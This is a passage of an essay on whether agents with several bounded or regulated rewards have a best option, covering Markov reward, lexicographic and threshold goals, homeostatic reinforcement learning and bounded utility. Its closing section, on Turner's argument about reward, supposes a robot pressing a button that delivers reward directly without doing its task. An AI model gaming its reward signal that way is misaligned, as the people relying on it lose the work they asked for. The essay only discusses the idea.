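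The example of A, B and C therefore rules out a reward that merely adds up, but not utility functions in general. The worst-case goal based on averages conflicts with those too. It scores both A and B at 0, so by independence, tossing a coin between them should be no better than choosing B. But the goal scores the toss at 5, and no utility function over histories can reproduce that preference for the toss. However, the same preference leads a solitary person to toss a coin between starvation and thirst.

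A Markov reward can fail even when a person has only one need. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists would explain this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. If utility is the square root of the total, the guaranteed reward is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Their second theorem states that if two Markov rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 put all conceivable histories in the same order, then the return from one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return from the other. The square root puts histories in the same order as the total but isn't a rescaled and shifted version of it, so no Markov reward has the square root as its return. A cautious person with one need would then pose the same problem as a person with two,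 and both can have a utility function.

### When one need always comes first

Lexicographic goals are a more serious difficulty, because some of them have no utility function. Weighted sums fail for someone who puts food first and uses water only to break ties. A gamble that leads to A 40% of the time and to B otherwise averages 4 food and 6 water. If C is altered to include a 1% chance of getting A instead, it averages 4.06 food and 3.96 water, so this person must prefer it to the gamble. For a weighted sum to agree, 0.06 units of food must outweigh 2.04 units of water, so food must count more than 34 times as much. If the chance of A is 0.1%, food must count more than 334 times as much, and the required weight grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Giving water no weight also fails, because the gamble and the original C would then tie at 4 food each, when the gamble should win on water.

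The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula works either if food and water can come in any quantity. Suppose a utility function did represent the preference. For each quantity of food, having 1 unit of water with it is better than having none, so there is a gap between the two utilities. Because more food always comes first, the gap for 2 units of food lies wholly above the gap for 1.9, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as possible quantities of food. But mathematicians can list the fractions one after another, and they can't do this for the quantities, which include irrational numbers. There are therefore more quantities than fractions, so no such utility function exists.

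Someone with these preferences can still have a best option. She finds the options with the most food, and among those she picks one with the most water. This works whenever the set of options is closed and bounded, which roughly means that the quantities have limits and that the limits themselves are on offer. If she can have any combination of food and water that adds up to 10 or less, her best option is 10 food and no water. If she can have any amount of food less than 10 but not 10 itself, she has no best option, but neither does someone who only maximises food. So a critic who shows that her preferences have no utility function hasn't shown that she has no best option.

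In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lexicographic preference for food over water breaks the continuity axiom, since no chance of more water makes up for even the smallest loss of food. Bowling and colleagues mention that Melvin Hausner dropped this axiom in 1953 and extended the theory to utilities with several dimensions. The result is coherent, but few people can have such preferences about food and water, because someone who always put food first would give up her last bottle of water for a crumb. Absolute priorities may be more common in morality, where someone might say that she wouldn't betray a friend for any sum of money. To test whether her priority is absolute, we would also have to ask whether she would take a well-paid job that carried a one-in-a-million risk of betraying the friend.

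### Goals with limits

Threshold goals set limits on some rewards instead of weighing them. Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such limits can mark out sets of acceptable policies that no single Markov reward can. In his example, two situations alternate, each with the same two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each situation. The example has the same structure as the case of the walker who likes variety.

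Suppose every walk by the canal earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the high street earns 0 on both. With γ at 0.9, the total on the first reward is 5.26 for taking the canal only in the mornings, 4.74 for taking it only in the evenings, 10 for always taking it and 0 for never taking it. The totals on the second reward are the negatives of these. Miura requires a total of at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. The two habits that vary the route meet both requirements, but always taking the canal fails the second and never taking it fails the first.

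The two rewards here are the same quantity with opposite signs. They set a lower and an upper limit on canal walks and don't correspond to two needs. Miura proves that limits can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as none of the policies involves chance and no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same frequencies of actions as an unacceptable one. This takes at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

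The method has trouble even with the walker if her choices can be random. Suppose she tosses a coin before every walk. Her canal total averages 5, which is within the limits, but on half of her days she takes the same route twice. Adding more rewards won't help, because by Miura's own condition, limits cannot exclude a policy whose frequencies are an average of those of acceptable policies. The coin-tosser's frequencies are exactly halfway between those of the two good habits. But if her situation in the evening includes a memory of the route she took that morning, a single reward of 1 for taking the other route expresses what she wants.

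Bowling and colleagues give an example of how goals with a limit conflict with independence. An agent goes left (L) or right (R) twice, so there are four possible histories. We can think of the first reward as food and the second as safety.

| History | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants as much food as possible on average, provided that its average safety is at least 0. It prefers a coin toss between RL and RR, which averages 0.5 food and 0 safety, to going LL for certain, because LL's safety of −1 is below the limit.

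Mixing each option equally with RR turns the toss into a 25% chance of RL and a 75% chance of RR, which averages 0.25 food and 0.5 safety. LL becomes an even chance of LL or RR, which averages 0.5 food and 0 safety. Both mixtures are now within the limit, and the second offers more food, so the agent's preference reverses. Independence forbids this reversal.

The paper also gives an example meant to violate continuity, but it wrongly treats RR as the worst of three options because RR supposedly breaks the limit. RR is in fact the only history in the table with positive safety. The example also mixes the middle option with the worst, whereas the axiom mixes the best with the worst. The example can be repaired by using LL as the worst option and mixing it with the best. Let the best option be the toss between RL and RR, with 0.5 food and 0 safety, and let the middle option be a toss between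 LR and RR, with no food and 0 safety. Continuity requires some mixture of the best option and LL to be exactly as good as the middle option. But the best option is already at the safety limit, so adding any chance of LL puts the mixture below the limit and makes it worse than the middle option. With no chance of LL, the mixture is the best option, which is better than the middle one. The agent is therefore never indifferent between the mixture and the middle option, which violates continuity.

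This goal has no expected-utility representation, but it has an optimum. To keep average safety at 0 or above, the agent must end up with RR at least half the time, so it can't average more than 0.5 food. It can reach that average by going right and then tossing a coin. The only deterministic policy that stays within the safety limit is RR, which gives no food. The best policy is therefore random, whereas an agent maximising a single reward in an ordinary Markov decision process never needs to randomise. Such an agent is a problem for defenders of a single utility function, but it doesn't support the claim that nothing is best for it.

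### Whether survival works like a limit

Hamidi and Deacon apply this reasoning to living things. They treat drives as limits because body temperature, acidity and salt concentration can all reach lethal levels. In their example, an animal gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". They conclude that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal, because the goal can violate independence and may require the animal to act at random, perhaps by foraging half the time.

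The first part is plainly right, since no mammal benefits from being as hot as possible. But a lethal limit applies to each life, while the constrained goals that violate independence limit averages. A single reward can easily express a lethal limit by giving the animal 1 point for each day it is alive and nothing after it dies. An animal that dies of cold or heat then loses the points for all its remaining days, and a comfortable animal gains nothing by getting warmer. This reward is bounded and Markov, and without discounting, the animal's expected total is the number of days it can expect to live.

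A survival budget limits the probability of death. Suppose an animal gets as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a budget of 1%. It would be indifferent between a safe meal and an identical meal that carried a 1% risk of being killed by a leopard, since both are within budget. It would also refuse a trip with a 1.1% risk, however much food it might find. Natural selection would presumably favour an animal that took the safe meal.

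The budget also leads to odd behaviour when the animal chooses between gambles. It would refuse a trip with a 2% risk, but would accept a coin toss between that trip and staying at home, because the overall risk is 1%. If the toss came out in favour of the trip, the animal would face a 2% risk again, and if it applied the same budget it would turn back. A regulator overseeing thousands of flights might reasonably set an average limit of this kind. Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that individual animals use one, and the existence of lethal limits isn't enough.

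They also quote Herbert Simon's remark that organisms "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough, and do not in general optimise. That may well be true of how animals search, but an agent that settles can still have a complete ranking of its options. A person who takes the first acceptable flat she sees may still be able to say which of ten flats she would have liked best.

### Options that nobody ranks

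The strongest case for step 4 of the critics' argument is an agent that has no rule for trading one reward for another. Suppose it prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Under this Pareto ordering, the agent has no preferences among A, B and C, so all three are maximal and none is an optimum.

An option is an optimum in a Pareto ordering only if it comes top, or equal top, on every reward. This can happen occasionally with two rewards but will be rare with twenty. It is more likely if the rewards have a ceiling. If nobody can use more than 10 units of food and 10 of water, a life with 10 of each would be an optimum. Shortage of time and resources usually prevents an agent from getting the most of every reward, as when the woman leaving work can't be with both her friend and her sister.

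In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen argued that an agent can choose sensibly without an optimum, an option at least as good as every other, as long as it picks a maximal option, one that no other option is better than. His example is Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. If the ass can't rank the haystacks, neither is an optimum, but both are maximal. Starving isn't maximal, since either haystack is better. So the ass should eat one of them, and we shouldn't infer from its choice that it ranked that one at least as high as the other.

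It is therefore hard to tell from a single choice whether someone has a utility function. One test is to improve an option slightly. If the ass is indifferent between the haystacks, an extra handful of hay on the left should make it choose that one. If it can't compare them, because the left one has more hay and the right one is fresher, it may still prefer neither after the handful is added. Whether such gaps in one's preferences are a disadvantage when others offer trades is a separate dispute.

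A Pareto ordering of all their needs can't fully describe people's preferences, because it wouldn't let anyone prefer a feast to a dry crust if the feast came with one sip less water. People make trades like that every day. But they might have rules for trading food against water and none for trading friendship against justice. Their preferences would then be partial, with optima in some choices and only maximal options in others. That would be enough for step 4 if the choices without an optimum included the choice of how to live.

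Hamidi and Deacon argue from evolution that such gaps exist, and so that completeness fails. They say that the ultimate goal of a living thing is to persist and replicate, and that this goal has no scalar optimum. Evolution keeps producing organisms that live in different ways, and in their view there is no way to rank grass against grasshoppers.

Completeness, however, is a condition on one agent's preferences over outcomes it might face, and no organism has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. Similarly, a champion sprinter can rank her own races even though nobody can say whether she is better than a champion chess player. We therefore can't infer from incomparability between species that any single organism has incomplete preferences.

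It is also unclear whose goal replication is supposed to be. Hamidi and Deacon agree that evolution has no purposes and so can't itself be an agent. If so, it has no preferences, complete or incomplete. If the goal belongs to the organism, we can compare its possible lives in obvious ways, such as by its chance of survival or its number of surviving offspring. A bacterium that divides into two healthy cells has done better than one that dries out. Vamplew and his colleagues, by contrast, think that evolution does optimise a single quantity and that only organisms have many objectives. The case for several human rewards doesn't depend on which view of evolution is right.

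Hamidi and Deacon try to connect evolution to the individual. They draw on theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves with variations and compete, so that something like natural selection happens within one lifetime. If that is how brains work, a person might contain aims as diverse as the species in a meadow. But in one of the models they cite, possible actions compete until one wins, and the person carries it out. The theory doesn't specify whether the winning actions would form an orderly pattern. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have offered a template for explaining how such a process could arise in the brain, and have not shown that it does.

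The closest human parallel to the meadow may be a choice between ways of life. Someone deciding whether to become a monk or a soldier knows that each life would teach her to judge by different standards, and she may find that neither set settles the choice in advance. If she can't compare the two lives, and making the monastery slightly better wouldn't decide the matter, then her preferences are incomplete on the choices that matter most.

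## The view that reward is bounded and regulated

People who hold that reward is bounded and regulated think many human goals work like thirst. A thirsty person wants water until she has had enough. After that, another litre is a nuisance, and several more are dangerous. On this view, a model in which the agent always wants more starts from a false assumption about people.

Herbert Simon gave an early version of this view in a 1956 paper on choice and the environment. He thought agents need only reach goals that are good enough, and, as Miłkowski recounts in *Models of Environment* (2016), he attributed much of their success to the structure of their surroundings. Simon imagined a simple creature that wanders over a surface dotted with heaps of food. It can see a few steps ahead and survive for a certain number of steps between meals. Suppose each step has a 1 in 20 chance of bringing food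 into view. A creature that can go 100 steps without eating has about a 1 in 170 chance of finding nothing in time (0.95^100). If it can go 200 steps, the chance is about 1 in 28,000, so it would gain very little by searching in the best possible way.

Simon then gave the creature several needs. He argued that it still does not have to weigh them against each other, because it can attend to whichever store is running low, so we need not assume it has a utility function. This works when resources are plentiful. If food and water are both scarce and lie in opposite directions, the creature has to give up some of one to get the other, so it needs a rule for trading them.

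*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* suggests how a brain might attend to the most pressing need. It compares the mechanism to a PID controller, a device that holds a quantity steady. A boiler's controller measures the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, then sets the heat according to how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The essay proposes that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the blood, does something similar for hunger. When the body runs short of sugar, the hypothalamus makes food matter more to the systems that choose actions, and after a meal it makes food matter less.

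The essay's best evidence is an experiment by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and a colleague on animals that disliked very salty water. When the animals first became short of salt, they went after the salty water at once, although they had never had a chance to learn that it could be pleasant. A reader asked why ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't explain this, since a reward can depend on the state of the body. The author agreed that it can, but answered that an animal learning such a reward by trial and error would first have to taste salt while deprived of it. Another reader thought the animals might have imagined the taste. The author admits in the essay that nobody yet understands in detail how even the control of hunger works.

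### Reward as a return to balance

A controller has a target, so we can describe its work as reducing a distance. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on this idea. They treat each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, as one dimension of a space. The body's present state is a point in the space, and so is the ideal state, in which every variable is at its set point. The *drive* D measures how far apart the two points are:

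D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the present levels, the starred letters are the set points, and m and n are numbers that the modeller chooses. If both are 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

Suppose the woman leaving work is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. By Pythagoras's theorem, her drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A sandwich would supply all the food she lacks, and a bottle would supply all the water.

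| Order | Drive at the start | After the first item | After the second | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1, then 4 |
| Drink, then eat | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2, then 3 |

The same bottle gives a reward of 4 if she has eaten and only 2 if she is still hungry. Keramati and Gutkin regard this as a strength of the model, because one need often suppresses interest in another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

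Both orders give a total of 5. The homeostatic reward is the difference formula from Bowling and colleagues, with minus the drive as the utility, so the intermediate drives cancel. Without discounting, the total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Since the drive can't fall below zero, nobody can earn more than the drive she starts with. Making herself thirsty doesn't raise the total, either. If she starts at the set point, runs until she is 4 units short of water and then drinks back to the set point, she earns −4 and then 4, for a total of 0.

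This model is consistent with much of what the critics say about human needs. It has as many dimensions as the body has regulated variables, and it limits total reward. But it also produces a single number, and it has an optimum, with every variable at its set point. It can also rank a balanced life first where weighted sums could not. In the earlier example, one life offered 10 units of food and no water, another offered 10 of water and no food, and a third offered 4 of each. If the set point is 10 of each, the first two lives leave a drive of 10 and the third leaves √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, so the third ranks first.

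The optimum in this model is a state of the body, the set point, but an animal that stays there earns no reward because it has no drive left to reduce. The largest single reward goes to an animal in terrible condition that suddenly gets everything it lacks. "The best reward" can therefore mean either the largest reward at one moment or the best state to be in.

Discounting decides which route to the set point is best. With γ at 0.9, eating first earns 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and drinking first earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, so the woman should drink first. In general,

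discounted total = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

where D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to earn more is to reduce the sum in the second bracket. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing, as long as γ is below 1.

If γ is exactly 1, the second term disappears and the route doesn't affect total reward. An animal that nearly dies of thirst before it recovers gets as much reward as one that drinks straight away. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals have to discount future reward in order to stay stable. Their inference depends on rewarding changes in drive. If an animal were instead penalized at every moment by the amount of its current drive, it would have a reason to hurry even without discounting.

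### Evidence for the model and where it strains

The model descends from the psychologist Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which dominated the study of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have any deficit. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. On the first day their temperature fell sharply, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, showing that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learns to do the same, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later.

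Experiments with stomach tubes were also hard for Hull's theory to explain. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water when it went into their mouths, but not when the same amount went directly into their stomachs, even though it quenched their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will lower the drive, and that the reward depends on this estimate, so water an animal can't taste isn't rewarding.

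This repair weakens the limit on total reward. Saccharin tastes as though it will reduce hunger, but it contains no energy. If an animal's brain keeps expecting it to reduce hunger, each sip can earn a reward while the hunger stays the same, so the next sip can earn one too. Keramati and Gutkin also give very palatable food a bonus, T, on top of the reward for any fall in drive. Suppose drive is the square of the distance from the set point, and a woman who is exactly at hers eats a dessert that takes her 2 units past it. Her drive rises from 0 to 4, but with a bonus of 12 she still earns 8. When her body burns off the excess, her drive falls back to 0 and she earns another 4. Each round earns her 12 in total, and she can repeat it as often as she likes.

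People sometimes exploit such loopholes. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* mentions bulimia and the story, perhaps untrue, that Romans vomited at banquets so they could eat more. The essay also suggests that many people would remove the controls on their pleasure if they could. So the limit on total reward holds only while the reward signal follows the body's needs.

### Whether the set point is a trivial optimum

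The homeostatic model is clearly not trivial in the way a flat reward is, since drinking when thirsty scores better than not drinking. A critic could still call it trivial while granting that it has an optimum.

Keramati and Gutkin start from physiology, so their model doesn't have to be fitted to whatever an animal does. We can take an animal's temperature, for example, without knowing what it will do next. They complain that psychologists have tended to argue in a circle, defining reward as what animals seek and then explaining behaviour by saying that animals seek reward.

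The model also makes testable predictions. If someone needs 4 units of water and nothing else, drinking 4 units gives a reward of 4, but drinking 6 gives only 2, because she overshoots, and drinking 10 gives −2. In models that multiply the size of a drink by the degree of thirst, the reward keeps rising as the drink gets larger. Keramati and Gutkin also predict what happens when an animal has been pressing a lever steadily for 1 gram of food at a time and the experimenter cuts the portion to an eighth of a gram. They expect a brief burst of pressing before the animal settles into a new, higher rate, because it waits for as long as usual, gets much less than it expected and has to make up the difference. A simple feedback controller would go from the low rate to the high one without the burst.

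This defence weakens as we assign set points more freely. Some physiologists think that body weight has no set point and settles where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe any such system as minimising an energy function whose lowest point is where the system settles. But the same is true of a marble in a bowl, and a set point inferred only from where a system settles explains no more than the fitted utility of the twitching creature. The reply also fails for a system that moves in a cycle, because its energy cannot keep decreasing and also return to its starting value.

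Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, which leaves out company and novelty, and that parents may sacrifice their own stability for their young. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield try to extend the theory to goals of every kind. They begin with what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but animals in nature receive no score. They have only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and must work out for themselves what these are worth. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people learn new set points for such things as money, health and moral worth, and value whatever brings them closer to those points.

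One of Juechems and Summerfield's examples is a student choosing a career. A standard planner would search an enormous number of possible futures for the one with the most reward. Juechems and Summerfield think she is more likely to settle on a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then reduce her distance from it by studying for her exams and seeing less of her friends. This is a plausible description of how people plan, but it takes the goal as given. The critics ask how she should choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming something else, and she can't answer that by measuring her distance from a goal she hasn't chosen yet.

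Learned set points are also harder to measure than temperature. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers stop work once they have earned a fixed amount, even on days when customers are plentiful, which suggests a set point for daily income. But the economist Henry Farber found in New York taxi records that drivers mostly worked longer when they could earn more. We could account for this by giving each driver a different set point for each day, but then we could fit any working hours.

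Juechems and Summerfield propose that the brain uses a map with many dimensions, on which the greatest need guides the choice, rather than valuing everything in a common currency. Their formula still combines the dimensions into one distance, with an exponent k that sets how much weight larger shortfalls get. Suppose someone is 4 units short of both food and water and can have either 2 units of food or 1 unit of each. If k is 1, the options are equally good, because both leave a total shortfall of 6 units. If k is greater than 1, 1 unit of each is better, because the other option leaves the person 4 units short of water and that larger shortfall gets more weight.

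| k | Distance left after 2 food | Distance left after 1 of each | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 11.7 | 12 | 2 food |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1 of each |
| Extremely large | 4 | 3 | 1 of each |

In the last row, only the larger deficit counts. But every row ranks the two offers and would rank any others, so a person with a fixed k has complete preferences over the states on the map. Juechems and Summerfield therefore still have a single scale, though its weights are no longer fixed.

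They also concede that some behaviour is unrelated to set points. People buy shoes on impulse, take another bite of dessert when they are full and linger at parties after doing their social duty.

The set point is therefore a real and informative optimum for bodily needs, but it is much less informative about a whole life. The monk and the soldier may both have enough food, water and warmth, and they would then get the same score in the model.

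### What boundedness does and does not imply

Some simple functions show that reward can be bounded and still have a maximum, although critics sometimes infer from the bound that nothing maximises it. Let x be the amount of something good, and suppose an agent can have any amount from 1 upwards.

| Utility | Does it have an upper limit? | Best amounts |
|---|---|---|
| x | No | None |
| 1 − 1/x | Yes, 1 | None |
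| The smaller of x and 10 | Yes, 10 | Every amount from 10 up |
| Minus the distance from x to 10 | Yes, 0 | Only 10 |

Under the first function, a larger amount is always better. The second function has a limit, but no amount reaches it. The philosopher John Pollock described a similar case, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that never stops improving. If the wine's value after x years is 1 − 1/x, waiting another year is always better than opening it now, but if she always waits, she never drinks it. She should pick a year that is good enough, such as the hundredth, when the wine is worth 0.99. Simon recommended satisficing to agents who can't find the best option, but here it is the right policy even for someone who knows all the facts, because there is no best option.

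The third function describes someone who wants 10 units and doesn't care about having more. She satisfices, but she also maximises a utility function that is flat above 10 units. So people who stop when they have enough may still be maximising. The fourth function describes a set point, with exactly one best amount.

By the extreme value theorem, if options can be described by a finite list of quantities, at least one is best whenever the set of options is closed and bounded and utility is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. To see why, suppose the options have utilities as close as we like to 1 but never above it. We can choose one option worth at least 0.9, another worth at least 0.99, another worth at least 0.999, and so on. Because the quantities are bounded, we can pick out an endless series of these options that approaches a single point. That point is itself an option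 because the set is closed, and its utility must be 1 because utility has no jumps.

The theorem can fail if we drop any of its conditions. The woman who could have any amount of food less than 10, but not 10 itself, had no best option because her set of options wasn't closed. She also has no best option if 10 is available but makes her ill, so that her utility climbs as the amount approaches 10 and drops to zero at 10. The conditions already imply a limit on utility, so the theorem doesn't need to assume one. Even a person whose utility equals the amount of food, x, has a best amount if her kitchen holds only 20 units.

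Guaranteeing that the best option is unique takes a further condition, such as that a mixture of any two equally good options is always available and always better than either. Two options then can't both be best, because their mixture would be better. For example, someone with a set point of 10 food and 10 water is equally badly off with 10 food alone or 10 water alone, so the two tie if they are her only choices. If she can also have 5 of each, that option is better than both because it reduces her drive from 10 to about 7.

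An upper limit on reward therefore removes one obstacle to having a best option, the possibility that rewards grow without bound. But it doesn't guarantee that any option reaches the limit, or that only one does. The most promising way for critics to argue from the limit to step 4 is to appeal to the ties it can produce between options.

### Whether a limit on dopamine limits utility

Contributors to an online forum argued about whether brain chemistry shows that human utility is bounded. One of them pointed out that levels of dopamine and endorphins (the brain's own opioids) are limited, and that nerve cells can fire only so fast. He thought it very unlikely that a brain could handle infinite quantities, so he believed the human equivalent of a utility function was bounded.

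One reply was that a utility function only summarises an agent's choices and isn't a physical thing. Another contributor objected that a bounded signal can represent an unbounded scale. He suggested that dopamine might rise for a while when someone moves to a better state and then return to its usual level. A man who becomes rich might then end up no happier than before, though he greatly prefers his new state.

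For example, a light could flash whenever someone climbs a step of an endless staircase. The light has only two states, but it can signal every step of the climb. Keramati and Gutkin's reward also signals changes, but in their model progress ends at the set point. That limit comes from the regulated variables, since a signal of change doesn't require one.

A signal could also represent levels directly by compressing them into a limited range. If a state worth x produces a signal of x/(1 + x), then 1 becomes 0.5, 9 becomes 0.9 and 99 becomes 0.99. Larger values always produce larger signals, however large x is. But a nerve cell with only about a hundred distinguishable responses will respond the same way to 999 and 9,999. Nerve cells can adjust their range to the rewards available, which reduces this problem within any one situation.

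The first contributor protested that his case rested on the whole brain being finite, not just on dopamine. This is a better argument, since a brain with a finite number of states can store only a finite number of different values. But a finite brain can follow a rule such as "saving more lives is always better" and apply it to numbers too large to imagine. The rule ranks infinitely many outcomes, and none of them is the best. To find out whether a person's utility is bounded, we would have to learn which gambles she accepts.

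### Why decision theorists want utility to be bounded

Decision theorists have their own reasons for bounding utility, and none of them involves the brain. The oldest is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is

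½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. Anyone who maximises the average should give up everything she owns to play, although half the time she will win only 2.

Bernoulli answered that each extra coin is worth less to a person the more she has. This solves the original gamble, but if utility has no limit, we can raise the prizes until their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the problem returns. Bounding utility removes the problem. If no prize can have a utility above 1,024, the first ten prizes each add 1 to the gamble's expected utility and all the later ones together add only 1, for a total of 11.

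Leonard Savage's axioms, published in 1954, imply that utility is bounded. Savage went further than von Neumann and Morgenstern by deriving both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions that he needed an extra axiom for cases with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, this axiom requires that if someone prefers one gamble to every prize she could win from a second, she likes the first gamble at least as much as the second.

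Suppose her utility has no upper limit, and let G be a St Petersburg gamble in units of utility. Let G⁺ be the same gamble with a slightly better prize for heads on the first toss. G's average payoff is infinite, so she prefers G to any single prize, including every prize that G⁺ could pay. By Savage's extra axiom, she therefore likes G at least as much as G⁺. By the same reasoning, she likes G⁺ at least as much as G, so she must be indifferent between them. But G⁺ pays more than G on one result and the same on all the others, so another of Savage's axioms requires her to prefer G⁺. This contradiction shows that her utility can't be unbounded. If her utility is capped at 1,024, the contradiction doesn't arise, because G is then worth only 11 and she no longer prefers it to every prize that G⁺ could pay.

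One can also take the contradiction as evidence against the axioms, as the essay *Utility need not be bounded* does. It traces the problem to how Savage handled infinite gambles. Savage asked the agent to rank every possible assignment of prizes to states of the world, and the essay compares these assignments to all functions from numbers to numbers, many of which have no well-defined average. Its revised axioms allow everything Savage's did, and unbounded utility too. Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) had already tried something similar. It extended Savage's result and several related theorems to unbounded utility, using a condition on what happens when we cut off a gamble's most extreme prizes.

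In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano derived a contradiction from much weaker assumptions than Savage's full theory. He considered an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before. For example, the prizes could be worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a gamble could pay 1 with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, 9 with probability ⅛, and so on. Replacing each prize with an even chance of the next prize up and an even chance of nothing is an improvement, since half of 3 is more than 1, half of 9 is more than 3, and so on. The new gamble should therefore be better than the old one.

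But overall, the new gamble pays nothing with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, 9 with probability ⅛, and so on. This is the old gamble without its first prize, so it should be worse. Someone with unbounded utility has to give up at least one plausible principle, most obviously the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole.

A comment on Christiano's post replies that the trouble comes from the gambles. If the probabilities of extreme prizes shrink fast enough, the average prize is finite even though the prizes have no limit. For example, if prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the average is 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + …, which is 3. An agent could have unbounded utility and face only gambles like this one. But she would have to be sure that she will never have reason to assign probabilities like those in the St Petersburg gamble,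 and it is hard to see what would justify that certainty.

Bounded utility also has a counterintuitive implication. Suppose someone's utility for saving lives approaches a limit. Once she can save enough lives for certain, she will refuse to take even a small risk with them, no matter how many more she could save. Some people find this harder to accept than the paradoxes. But a single utility function can have this implication without contradiction, and the infinite gambles are a problem for such functions mainly when utility has no limit. If the critics' first premise were true of human utility as well as of reward signals, expected-utility models of people would be easier to defend.

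## The view that reward shapes agents without being their goal

In most arguments about whether a best reward exists, people assume that an agent would try to get it. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, challenged that assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward trains an agent by changing how it tends to act, and that the agent may come to want something else. If so, an agent could have a best reward and not pursue it.

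Turner distinguishes agents that pursue reward from agents that merely receive a lot of it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would rather get the reward signal without the pizza than eat the pizza and get no signal.

### How reward changes a policy

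Turner's argument fits policy-gradient methods best. In these, a program chooses its actions at random, with certain probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities according to the rewards that follow. Suppose a cleaning robot that comes across litter picks it up with probability p and otherwise drives past. A single adjustable number, θ, determines p:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

If the robot picks up the litter and gets a reward R, a simple method called REINFORCE increases θ by αR(1 − p), where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose θ starts at 0, which makes p 50%, and α and R are both 1. After one success, θ is 0.5 and p is 62%. After a second, p is 71%. Driving past earns a reward of 0, so θ stays the same.

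The reward appears only in the rule that adjusts θ. The robot has to recognise litter, but it doesn't need to sense reward or know that it exists. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would want.

Turner describes a person in the same way. Someone goes out for pizza after work, thinking that it will be fun to see her friends and that the pizza shop is nearby. The taste triggers a reward, which makes her more likely to think and act this way in similar situations. If she had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and moved her a little closer to wanting reward for its own sake. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general,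 and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it equally favours agents that want something else that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, then a robot that wants reward, one that wants to reach the bin and one that wants to reach red objects will all do equally well. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. This shows that training on reward doesn't guarantee an agent that wants reward, but we can't tell from it which of the possible goals an agent will end up with.

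The goals lead to different actions when the robot discovers a button that delivers reward directly. Turner thinks a robot that already cares about litter would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and the litter would stay on the floor. He similarly thinks few people would want a wire in the reward centre of the brain, because they already care about other things, such as their dogs.

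Turner also denies that the theorems about optimal policies apply to people. If people learned by repeatedly updating the value of every situation, he says, the high value of cocaine on the other side of the world would spread back through each step of the journey, and they would set off to get it. But a learner is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it tries every action, and an animal that did so would soon die.

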